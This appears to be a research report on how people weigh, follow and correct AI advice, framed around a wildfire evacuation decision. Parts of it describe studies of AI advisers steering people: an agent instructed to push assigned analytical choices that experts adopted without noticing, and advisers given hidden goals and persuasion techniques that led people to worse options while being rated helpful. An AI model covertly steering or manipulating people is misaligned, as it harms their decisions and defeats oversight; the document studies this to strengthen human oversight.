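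Weather forecasters have estimated probabilities much better than doctors or political experts. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) compared several years of Chicago rain forecasts with the weather that followed, and found that the stated probabilities closely matched how often it rained. In *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting*, Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead (1981) made a similar comparison for doctors who saw patients with coughs. When the doctors thought pneumonia was almost certain, X-rays confirmed it in no more than about a fifth of patients. Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) collected forecasts from 284 political experts over two decades. Events they had called impossible or nearly so happened about 15% of the time.

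A weather forecaster answers the same question every day, finds out the next day what happened, and starts from statistical guidance that already contains the base rate. A political expert may wait years for an answer and can then argue about what it means. The doctors may have raised their probabilities because missing a case of pneumonia is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray. An official who raises the probability of a fire for the same kind of reason, and then applies a low threshold for acting, counts the harm of a missed fire twice.

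Emergency officials, who order only a handful of evacuations in a career, get little of the forecasters' practice.

### Rare events on paper and in experience

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave people a choice much like deciding whether to evacuate. They could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10% chance of losing 32. Some people read these numbers, while others learned about the options by pressing two unmarked buttons as often as they liked before choosing. Among those who read the numbers, 64% took the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who learned by pressing the buttons.

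People tend to give a rare event too much weight when they read about it and too little when they learn about it from experience. Chance explains part of this description-experience gap, because people in the experiment typically pressed each button about seven times, and a 10% event fails to appear in seven tries 48% of the time. Tyszka and Zielonka (2017), in *Large Risks with Low Probabilities*, a collection on flooding, list two other explanations. Recent outcomes have extra influence, and putting a rare event in writing may itself draw attention to it.

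An official could make both errors at different times. When first told that a fire has a 5% chance of destroying the town, the official may treat the chance as higher than 5%. After years of alarms with no disaster, the same official may treat a 5% chance as zero.

### What "likely" means

AI systems and human advisers often express probabilities in words instead of numbers, and people interpret the same words very differently. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent (1964) recalled a 1951 US intelligence report that called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent, who had helped to produce the report, meant a probability of about 65%. He asked colleagues who had agreed to the wording what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

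Official definitions only partly correct how people interpret probability words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "very likely" as a probability above 90%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, found that readers typically took it to mean a much lower probability, even when they had the definitions in front of them. Printing the number range next to the phrase brought their interpretations closer to the definition.

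Definitions also vary between fields. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) asked radiologists for probabilities on a scale with labels common in radiology reports. On that scale "very unlikely" covers 10% to 30% and "possible" starts at 50%, while the climate panel uses "very unlikely" for probabilities below 10%. An official who heard that a fire was "very unlikely" to arrive would probably wait, even though the radiology scale's range for those words is two to six times an evacuation threshold of 5%.

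### What training and averaging achieve

Training improves people's probability estimates a little. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports on four years of a forecasting tournament in which some volunteers took a course lasting less than an hour. The course taught them, among other things, to start from a base rate and to average several estimates, and it made their forecasts 6% to 11% more accurate. Feedback does not always improve estimates. In an experiment reported in *Mental Models and Learning* (Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel, 2024), many people kept neglecting the base rate over many rounds of feedback, apparently because they were confident in their first answer and paid little attention to the results.

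Averaging several people's estimates can do more, provided that their errors differ. If each of n people has the same error variance, and any two people's errors have a correlation of r, the average has a fraction

r + (1 − r)/n

of one person's error variance. Ten people with independent errors cut it to 10%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the figure is 55%, and no number of extra people can bring it below 50%. An emergency centre that wants the benefit should therefore have people write down their estimates before they talk to each other or look at the AI's.

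Large groups can be well calibrated. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about a million questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The pooled forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were biased in some high-stakes areas, which are the areas most like evacuations.

### How a recommendation moves a belief

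Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, measured in unusual detail how AI advice changes people's probability estimates. ("DGP" stands for data-generating process, here whatever makes the AI recommend one answer over the other.) They showed 377 Americans 160 photographs of faces. For each photograph, participants moved a slider to give the probability that the person was over 21. An "AI Assistant" then displayed either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could change their answer. One of their answers, chosen at random from before or after the advice, determined their chance of a $6 bonus, so they had a financial incentive to answer honestly both times. The experiment produced 60,252 usable pairs of estimates, one from before the advice and one from after.

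Participants were right 61.8% of the time before getting the AI's advice and 66.2% of the time after, counting any estimate over 50% as a guess of "over 21". The AI was right 76.3% of the time, and nine in ten participants would have done better by copying it.

In 78.6% of cases people did not change their answer. When they did, the change was largest if the advice contradicted a confident belief. Advice that confirmed a confident belief moved it by less than one percentage point on average. Among people who had put the chance of "over 21" at 10% or less, the average estimate rose from 2.5% to 31.8% after the advice contradicted them. Those who were only slightly on the wrong side of 50% moved by about 8 points.

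Bayes' rule predicts nearly the reverse. The AI recommended "over 21" for 82.5% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who were not, so an "over 21" recommendation should multiply the odds that a person is over 21 by 2.75. Multiplying the odds changes a probability estimate by the most percentage points when the estimate starts near the middle of the scale.

| Belief before "More likely Over 21" | After, by Bayes' rule | After, in the experiment |
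|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 6.6% | 31.8% |
| About 45% | About 69% | About 53% |
| About 70% | About 87% | About 70% |

Under Bayes' rule, a person who moves from 2.5% to 31.8% must treat the advice as multiplying the odds by 18, while one who moves from 45% to 53% must treat the same advice as multiplying them by about 1.4. Grether's formula can't produce this pattern either, because it applies the same weights whatever the starting belief. Kovach and colleagues fitted it with an extra term for a general lean towards one answer. The fitted formula gave a weight of 0.51 to the advice and 0.78 to people's own belief, and captured 42% of the predictable variation.

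A simpler rule captured 91%. It assumes that people treat the advice as a claim that the probability is above or below 50%. They keep their belief if it is already on that side, and otherwise move it part of the way to 50% (56% of the way in the best fit). Someone at 2.5% who was advised that the probability was above 50% would move to about 29%. The rule describes the average better than it describes every individual. When Kovach and colleagues replaced 50% with a separate cut-off for each person, the rule suited about two-thirds of participants, and Grether's formula fitted the rest better.

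The Bayesian figures in the table assume that, once the true age is fixed, the AI's errors are unrelated to the participant's. This is doubtful because both estimates came from the same photograph. Kovach and colleagues point out that a Bayesian could justify almost any shift by assuming the right relationship between the errors, but could not justify a shift away from exactly 0% or 100%. Participants often moved a long way from those extremes.

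Those large shifts may be more reasonable than they seem. Someone who answers 2.5% after looking at a face for four seconds is probably overconfident. If people in that position were wrong a quarter of the time, the correct answer after the advice would be about 48%, and 31.8% would be too low. Kovach and colleagues tested a version of the Bayesian model that treats extreme answers as less extreme than stated, and it still fitted worse. But a surprising recommendation may also make people look again at the photograph, which would be sensible.

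Half the participants were told how often the AI was right overall and separately for people over and under 21. Their beliefs shifted in much the same way as those of participants who were not told.

Guessing ages online is very different from ordering an evacuation, but the pattern would cause problems if it carried over. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that the fire will reach the town, and the AI advises that this is unlikely. The official already thinks so, keeps the estimate at 10%, and evacuates the town because the risk is above the 5% threshold. But if the advice were as informative as "More likely Under 21" was in the experiment, the risk would be 2.7%, which is below the threshold. Advice that only distinguishes "likely" from "unlikely" does little to help with evacuation decisions, which depend on differences between low probabilities.

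### Radiologists who saw the AI's probabilities

Giving a number does not solve the problem alone. Agarwal and colleagues had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 patients, with and without the AI's probabilities and with and without the patient's clinical history. The researchers measured accuracy against the averaged opinion of five experienced specialists, because most of the conditions have no definitive test. The radiologists saw 50 examples of the AI's output before starting. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them.

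The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's probabilities by about 18% of the usual gap between the two, but their accuracy did not improve on average. The AI's predictions made them more accurate when it gave a condition a very low probability, and less accurate when the probability was in the middle range. The predictions helped radiologists who were unsure without them and harmed those who were already confident that a condition was absent. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, did make the radiologists more accurate.

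Agarwal and colleagues estimated the two weights in Grether's formula and found that the radiologists gave their own view a weight of 0.88 and the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias. But giving the AI too little weight can't explain why its advice made some readings worse, because even a small move in the right direction improves an estimate. The radiologists also treated the AI as an independent second opinion, even though both had examined the same image.

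Treating the AI's estimate as independent evidence can mislead even a radiologist who barely trusts the AI. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist puts one patient at 30% because of a faint shadow. The AI also gives 30%, based on the same shadow, so it adds no information and the radiologist should stay at 30%. But 30% is well above the base rate, so a radiologist who treats it as new evidence will raise the estimate, to 62% at full weight and to about 38% at a weight of 0.26. In 22.5% of the real readings, treating the AI as independent implied a change in the wrong direction, and in those readings access to the AI did reduce accuracy.

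Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, for these radiologists, most cases would be better sent either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its output. If people combined the information correctly, far more cases would benefit from using both the AI and a radiologist. The average result does not apply to every radiologist, since nearly half did improve with the AI. The experiment was also short, and people might learn which of the AI's probabilities to discount after months of working with the same system.

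In both experiments, people gave the AI less weight than its record justified. Kovach and colleagues reanalysed the radiologists' data and found signs of the pattern they had seen in their own data. The radiologists' estimates changed most when a confident AI prediction contradicted a confident radiologist. Contrary advice may therefore sway an official with a strong view about a fire more than it sways other officials.

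### When an AI's confidence is useful

People can combine their own confidence with an AI's quite sensibly when the task is transparent. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez used a card-guessing experiment to test whether it helps to align the AI's confidence with the person's. People became steadily more likely to guess red as either their own confidence in red or the AI's rose. Recalibrating the AI's forecasts cut the largest reversal, in which higher confidence went with a lower chance of red, from 20 percentage points to 12. There was strong evidence that this helped people whose first guess had been right, whom the AI now misled less often, but only weak evidence that it helped those whose first guess had been wrong.

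An overseer needs to know which of an AI's answers are likely to be wrong, and good calibration doesn't guarantee this. An AI that is right 66% of the time and always reports 66% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) studied how well an AI's confidence separates the two, measured as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 means that confidence separates them no better than chance, and a score of 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

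In one experiment, 110 people watched coloured dots move down a screen for three seconds and said which of four colours was most common. Each person worked with one of five simulated AIs.

| AI accuracy | How well confidence separates right from wrong | People before advice | People after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
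| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

People did better with an AI that was right 55% of the time and indicated when it was wrong than with one that was right 66% of the time and did not. With the 55% AI, they came close to the best possible result, which would be about 81% if its errors were independent of theirs. A person would reach that score by following the AI whenever it was right and otherwise keeping their own answer.

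This is the most hopeful result for human oversight in this group of experiments, but the conditions favoured the participants. They recorded their own answer first, saw the correct answer after every trial and had 100 trials to learn what the AI's confidence meant. Rescaling the AI's confidence can also correct poor calibration afterwards, but correcting poor separation usually requires changing the model or its training. An agency buying a system should ask for both measures, taken on fires like those it handles.

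### AI against the best human forecasters

An overseer with good judgment can no longer safely assume that they will forecast world events better than an AI. The forecasting site Metaculus runs a regular contest between its professional forecasters and AI bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. According to Metaculus, 173 bots answered 297 scored questions in the spring contest.

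The best individual forecasters were still human, with four of the ten professionals beating every bot. The choice of bots for a team also mattered. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points, because averaging poor forecasts does not remove the faults they share.

ForecastBench, a separate test, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute announced the result in July 2026 in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work and so has a stake in the answer, disputes the result in *Not So Fast*. It says that language models have not matched its forecasters in its own small sample of client questions. It also objects that tournament questions are short-term, which is a fair objection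 because it limits what any of these contests can show.

When people and AI are about equally good, combining their judgments beats using either alone only if they make different mistakes. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, compared human and language-model errors on forecasting and social science questions and found a positive correlation, so people and models tend to be wrong in the same direction on the same questions. Asking the models to focus on what others might have missed reduced this overlap but did not reliably remove it.

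Byun and Wilder also proved that if an AI's errors are unrelated to a person's, or tend to go the other way, a cautious person who doesn't know how good the AI is can give its forecast a small weight and be sure of improving on average. The forecast must have at least some known minimum connection with the truth. If the errors tend to go the same way, the guarantee holds only when the AI is good enough and the person's own estimates are noisy enough to outweigh the overlap. A skilled official can be sure of less improvement from an unfamiliar system than a less skilled one can.

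### Local emergencies with little data

The forecasting contests show that an official should not assume an unaided guess beats a good AI system. They are much weaker evidence on whether the AI is right about the fire above this town. The professionals in the Metaculus contest worked as a team of ten, while the official may be alone. The contest questions also concerned events with plenty of public information to search, and the official may be relying on local facts unavailable to any AI system.

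The official needs to know whether the fire will arrive, but also how many people will get out if the order is issued now and how many if it is issued at two. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, argues that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional forecasting questions, but lists conditional questions like these among those where nobody yet knows how well that success will hold up.

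Scarce data limits both people and AI. If 5 of the last 100 fires reached the town, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. If 1 of the last 20 did, it could be anywhere from well under 1% to about 25%. A 5% threshold for acting falls inside both ranges, so the local record alone is not enough to decide whether to evacuate. Records from other towns would narrow the range, if those towns really are similar.

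The same shortage makes it hard to tell whose probabilities to trust. Suppose an official or an AI system gives certain fires a 30% chance of arriving when the true chance is 50%. A county might wait decades for ten such fires, and even then there is about a one-in-six chance that three or fewer would arrive, which would make the forecasts look well calibrated.

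## Experiments on how far people follow AI advice

An official who can't tell from past fires whether an AI system's forecasts are any good still has to decide how far to follow them. Psychologists study such decisions with a procedure called the judge-advisor system. A person answers a question alone, sees the advice and then gives a final answer, and the experimenter compares the two answers to measure the advice's effect. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on AI advice, 20 of which used this sequence. A few showed the advice together with the question. Officials would probably see advice that way in practice, but the experimenter then can't tell what the person would have answered alone.

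### Weight on advice

When the answers are numbers, researchers often report the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Suppose the official thinks emptying the town will take 3 hours, the AI estimates 5 hours, and the official settles on 3.5. The official has moved half an hour of the two-hour gap between the estimates, so the weight on advice is 0.25. The weight is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who copies it.

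The average weight people give to advice can misrepresent how individuals respond. If a quarter of officials copy the AI and the rest ignore it, the average is 0.25, even though no official moved a quarter of the way toward the AI's answer. This problem arises in practice because many people don't move at all, as Kovach and colleagues found in their age-guessing experiment.

Even a low weight on AI advice can change a decision. Suppose an official evacuates at any risk above 5%. If the official's initial estimate is 2% and the AI says 30%, a weight of 0.11 is enough to trigger an evacuation. If the initial estimate is 10% and the AI says 1%, a weight of 0.56 is needed to prevent one. An official who gave both forecasts a weight of 0.25 would evacuate in both cases, so the AI's forecast would change only the first decision.

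### How much weight is right

The best weight depends on how accurate the person and the AI are, and on whether they make the same mistakes. Let h be the typical size of the official's errors, a the typical size of the AI's, and r the correlation between them. If neither errs consistently in one direction, the weight that gives the smallest errors on average is

best weight = (h² − r × h × a) ÷ (h² + a² − 2 × r × h × a)

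If the AI and the official are equally accurate, the best weight on the AI's estimate is 0.5. If the AI's errors are half the size of the official's and the two sets of errors are uncorrelated, the best weight is 0.8. If the correlation is instead 0.5, the best weight is 1, and the official's own estimate adds nothing. So whether a weight of 0.8 is too high, too low or right depends on how accurate each is and how correlated their errors are.

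Following advice counts as over-reliance only when the advice is worse than the person's own judgment. The official who raised the estimate from 3 hours to 3.5 made it worse if the town takes 3 hours to empty, but moved in the right direction and not far enough if it takes 5. Even the best policy leads to some over-reliance, because an official who does best by always following a more accurate AI will sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one.

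Many researchers define over-reliance more loosely. Raees and Papangelis describe it as accepting incorrect AI advice, even when the person would have been wrong anyway. They also warn against measuring only how often people agree with the AI or switch to its answer, because neither figure shows whether switching was a good idea. Self-reported trust is also a poor guide to whether people follow the right advice.

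### Aversion and appreciation

Early experiments seemed to contradict each other. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, let people watch a statistical model make forecasts and then choose whether to bet on the model or on a human forecaster. People who had seen the model make mistakes were less willing to bet on it, even when they had also seen it beat the human. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, asked people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave everyone the same advice, and let them revise their guesses. They measured "weight on advice", the fraction of the distance from the first guess to the advice that a person moved. It averaged 0.45 among people who thought an algorithm had produced the advice and 0.30 among those who thought it came from other people.

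The two results are compatible. The people guessing weights had not seen the algorithm fail, while those in the forecasting experiments had. An official using a new system has not seen it fail either, but one who has just evacuated the town because of its false alarm has. "Appreciation" is also relative here, because a weight of 0.45 on the advice is still less than people should give an adviser as good as themselves.

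Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024), in *Trust and Reliance on AI*, found clearer evidence of over-reliance. They paid participants according to the results of their decisions. Merely knowing that advice came from an AI led participants to follow it even when it contradicted the available information and their own assessment. This often cost them money and sometimes harmed other people, which matters for a decision like evacuation, where residents suffer the consequences of an official's mistake.

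*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by about 0.23 standard deviations. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's help 69%. In another, on classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%.

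The same pattern held across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, which were published between 2020 and mid-2023. Combining human and AI judgment tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better. They suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to defer. AI systems have improved greatly since then, so adding a person's judgment now reduces accuracy on more tasks, unless people have become much better at deciding when to defer.

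Few of these experiments say much about professionals. In the newer set that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 of the 22 experiments used novices.

### Analysts whose AI had a random opinion

The most detailed experiment on professionals is a randomised trial from Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin reported it in October 2026 in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*. The trial involved 50 analysts who specialise in causal inference, the use of statistics to work out what caused what. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the common assumption behind the trial, which is that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter.

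The analysts worked for about an hour with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs code. Their client was a fictional farming cooperative that had offered its members an advisory service. About 40% of members had signed up. The board wanted to know whether to expand the service or end it, and would expand it only if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%. The board did not say how to measure productivity.

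Each analyst had to make four technical decisions before reaching a recommendation. Each decision had two defensible options, and the choice between them could move the estimated benefit by several percentage points, enough to put it on either side of the board's threshold. For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had instructions to raise its preference when the decision came up and make the best honest case for it. It was not allowed to lie, invent data or hide unwelcome results, and it could change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know about the coin flips or the instructions.

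If the agent had no influence, analysts would have agreed with its preference half the time. They agreed 86% of the time. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026) gives the figure for each decision:

| Decision | Options | Agreed with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | Equally, or by how much they produce | 90% |
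| How to compare farms | Changes before and after joining, or a direct comparison with statistical adjustments | 82% |
| Which farms to cover | Those that signed up, or all members | 81% |

Roughly 86% of analysts chose an option when the agent favoured it, and roughly 14% chose it when the agent favoured the alternative. The agent's preference changed the choice in about 72% of cases (margin of error 60% to 83%).

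According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, the agent offered a view before the analyst did in 77% of decisions. In 39% of decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Stating a preference first gave analysts only limited protection from the agent's influence. In the 38 cases where they did so, 60% changed their minds when the agent disagreed, compared with 6% when it agreed. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a plan, then accepted the agent's objections to two parts of it in a single line.

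### The final recommendation

The agent's preference had a smaller effect on the recommendation itself. When the agent favoured expanding the service, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it favoured ending it. If the agent's preference made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time, so Herdağdelen and colleagues could not rule out that it had no effect. They also tested whether the agent led analysts to make recommendations that contradicted their own estimates, and found an effect of 23 percentage points that was even less certain.

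The analysts did not keep control of the recommendation, because the agent had already influenced their estimate and the board's threshold then left little room for judgment. Herdağdelen and colleagues could correctly predict 82% of recommendations to expand or end the service from only the four coin flips for the technical decisions. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, so it deserves less confidence than the 86% figure.

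The same thing could easily happen with a fire. Suppose an AI system puts the chance that the fire will "reach the town" at 30% if that includes embers landing on roofs, and at 4% if it means only the main front. The official's threshold for evacuating is 5%. Whoever chooses the definition largely decides whether to evacuate, and the official may never learn that there was more than one definition to choose from.

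### What the analysts remembered

After the task, the analysts explained each decision in writing without access to their conversations with the agent. In these explanations, 77% of the analysts repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Just over half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. The analysts recalled most of their decisions accurately, so they had not simply forgotten what they did.

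The analysts may still have been aware of the agent's influence. They were asked why they had chosen one option over another, and someone who finds an argument convincing may repeat it without saying where it came from. Herdağdelen and colleagues accept that analysts may have been persuaded or may just have gone along. Either way, a supervisor who read the explanations would have seen little sign that the agent had shaped the analysis. The analysts' confidence would not have helped either, because it was similar in both groups. On a scale from 0 to 100, those who followed the agent on all four technical decisions rated their confidence at 71 on average, and those who resisted at least once rated it at 73.

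Turner (2026) concludes in *AI advice and expert judgment* that an analysis can have correct code and calculations but still depend on choices its author barely considered. A reviewer who looks only for errors will find nothing wrong.

The trial measured how much the agent influenced professionals, but did not establish whether that influence made their work worse. Both options were defensible, so the 86% is not a rate of over-reliance.

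### Analysts who did not use the agent

Another 11 analysts did the task without the agent. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese account, reports that 55% of their analyses had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those by analysts who used the agent. The analysts without the agent also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes compared with 65.

This is the best argument in the trial for using the agent, but it is weaker than the percentages make it look. The 55% is 6 out of 11 people, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 83%. More importantly, these analysts chose to work without the agent. People who avoid AI tools may differ in skill, working habits or effort, and any of these could explain part of the gap. Random assignment would have settled the question. Still, the gap is large, and it is reasonable to expect that banning the agent would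 remove its influence but lead to more ordinary mistakes.

### How far the trial applies to an evacuation

The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years of professional experience in analysis. The data were synthetic, and no real farm depended on the answer. An official who has lived in the town for 20 years may have firmer views about which roads will jam, but experience may not solve the problem. IT之家 reports that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, although with 50 people the trial could have missed moderate differences. Herdağdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, which is later than they should have.

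A more serious limit is that the agent was told to argue for one side of every decision, and most AI systems are not. But they may have preferences without being instructed to. When the researchers ran the agent without assigned preferences, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. This result does not show how hard an uninstructed agent would argue for those options.

In the trial, coin flips determined which way the agent pushed each analyst, so its influence roughly cancelled out across the group. That would not happen if the agent had consistent preferences. If ten counties used the same system and it always favoured the narrow definition of a fire reaching the town, they would all lean towards waiting, and their agreement would look like ten independent judgments.

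### Advisers built to mislead

The analysts' trial shows that AI advice influenced people, but not that it harmed them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarises an experiment that tested for harm, which Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in September 2026. The researchers asked 233 people to rate four options, one designed to be the best, in everyday decisions about money or emotions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a fight with a close friend. Participants then consulted an AI adviser and rated the options again.

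Some advisers were neutral. Others had a hidden goal of promoting a worse option, and some of these also used established persuasion techniques. The misleading advisers multiplied the odds that a person would prefer a worse option by about 5 to 8. In the decisions about money, the share of people who preferred a worse option rose by up to 38 percentage points. Even so, 87% of participants called the adviser with only a hidden goal helpful, and 79% said the same of the one that also used persuasion techniques, compared with 97.5% for the neutral adviser.

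Because the researchers had ratings from before the advice, they could see people abandon a better option for a worse one, which is over-reliance in the strict sense. But participants had nothing at stake when choosing a fitness tracker in an imaginary scenario, and an emergency agency is unlikely to buy a system designed to deceive it. The ratings of helpfulness are probably the more useful result. If an agency asks its staff whether an AI system is helpful, they could rate it highly even if it regularly leads them to worse decisions.

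### Cadets who kept their own answers

People don't always follow AI advice readily. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were of similar age and had also been to university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer.

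In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, they rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. The public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials. Cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public. They were also more doubtful about AI in general, with more of them disagreeing than agreeing that AI is more accurate than people, whereas the public clearly tended to agree.

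This is evidence against the idea that people accept whatever a machine tells them. It also suggests that an oversight programme designed only to make people more sceptical could do harm by encouraging them to reject correct advice even more often.

However, rejecting the advice was more reasonable than the design makes it look. Four of the eight kinds of advice were right and four were wrong, so a participant who always followed it would have been right about half the time. In untimed practice rounds the cadets were right 77% of the time. A cadet with anything like that accuracy did better by ignoring the advice altogether, even though this meant rejecting some advice that was right. The participants couldn't have known this, because some descriptions said that the adviser had undergone extensive testing. If the adviser had been right 90% of the time, rejecting its advice as often would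 have lowered their accuracy.

Members of the public averaged 52% correct in practice, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, so they had little judgment of their own for the advice to displace.

Kahn and colleagues suggest military training and familiarity with AI may explain why the cadets did better. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after ChatGPT had made AI far more familiar. The cadets were also mostly men, volunteered through a course and earned a little course credit. Any of these differences could have affected the results.

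The analysts followed their AI much more often than the cadets did, probably in part because every cadet had to answer before seeing the advice, while the analysts usually heard from the agent first. That cannot be the whole explanation, because analysts who had already taken a position still changed it 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. The analysts' questions had no single right answer, so changing sides could not make them wrong. The agent also gave them arguments, whereas the cadets got only a recommendation.

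### What makes people follow advice more or less

People tend to rely more on an algorithm when a task is hard. Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans Rely More on Algorithms than Social Influence as a Task Becomes More Difficult*, asked participants to estimate the size of crowds in photographs. As the task got harder, they relied more on advice from an algorithm than on advice from other people. This is reasonable if the task is easier for the AI than for them. But thick smoke can obscure a fire from both the official and the satellite, so the official may follow the AI most closely when it is least reliable.

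Confidence has mixed effects. People who already have a reasonable answer often resist advice, but the largest changes of belief in the age-guessing experiment came from confident people whom the AI contradicted. Confidence also protects people only if they have had time to form a view, and most of the analysts had not. An official who opens the AI's forecast before calling the crew on the ridge will be in much the same position. Time pressure and danger may change these results, and simulated emergencies are a better way to study their effects.

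Claims about an adviser's accuracy can influence people even when they aren't true. The West Point researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases with the first description and 4.6% with the second. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of good judgment, because an adviser that has passed extensive tests deserves more trust. But the descriptions were unrelated to how often the advice was right. The cadets were responding sensibly to a claim they could not check, and a salesperson could make the same claim. The descriptions made little difference to members of the public, who changed their answers in 11.7% and 11.4% of cases. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human also made little difference to either group, which is hard to reconcile with Klingbeil and colleagues' finding that the AI label alone causes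 over-reliance.

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, found that an AI's advertised accuracy affected how often people followed its advice, but the effect was smaller once they had seen how accurate the AI actually was.

People consider an AI adviser's reasons as well as its recommendation when choosing which one to consult. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) showed 121 people everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or spend more time with their children. Each person saw three AI advisers. The first recommended the choice that fitted the person's values, but gave reasons that did not fit them. The second appealed to the person's values but recommended the opposite choice. The third fitted the person's values in both its reasons and its recommendation. When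 asked which adviser they would consult, people picked the second most often, 40% of the time.

These dilemmas had no right answer, and choosing an adviser is different from obeying it. Still, the result suggests how bad advice could get past an overseer. An official who cares most about frail residents may be receptive to a recommendation to wait if the reason given is the strain of moving them, whether or not waiting is safer for them. Park and colleagues also found that people became more cautious as the AI's role grew. When the task was to consult an adviser, 12% wanted none of those offered, compared with 38% when the adviser would act on their behalf.

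Finally, people can reject bad advice more easily if they can check it, but checking takes time and skill. Iqbal (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals use the same AI agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more of the work finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Those with more expertise more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's work, so they finished less.

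This seems to conflict with the analysts' trial, where expertise offered no reliable protection. The likely explanation is that an expert can find a mistake in code, but checking can't show that yield per hectare is the wrong measure when both measures are defensible. AI advice on an evacuation contains both kinds of claim. An official can check in a minute whether the AI has wrongly assumed that a bridge is open. But the official has to decide whether a forecast should count embers as the fire reaching the town, and may not think to ask that question.

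## Experiments on catching and correcting AI errors

Correcting AI advice takes four steps: noticing that it may be wrong, establishing that it is, finding the right answer and acting on it. Suppose an AI wildfire forecast puts the risk to a town at 4% and recommends waiting. An official notices that the smoke looks too close for a risk that low, calls the crew on the ridge and learns that the wind has turned. The official then works out that the risk is nearer 30% and signs an evacuation order.

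If each of the four steps succeeds 80% of the time when the earlier ones have succeeded, the official corrects 41% of the AI's errors. Making any one step perfect would raise that to 51%.

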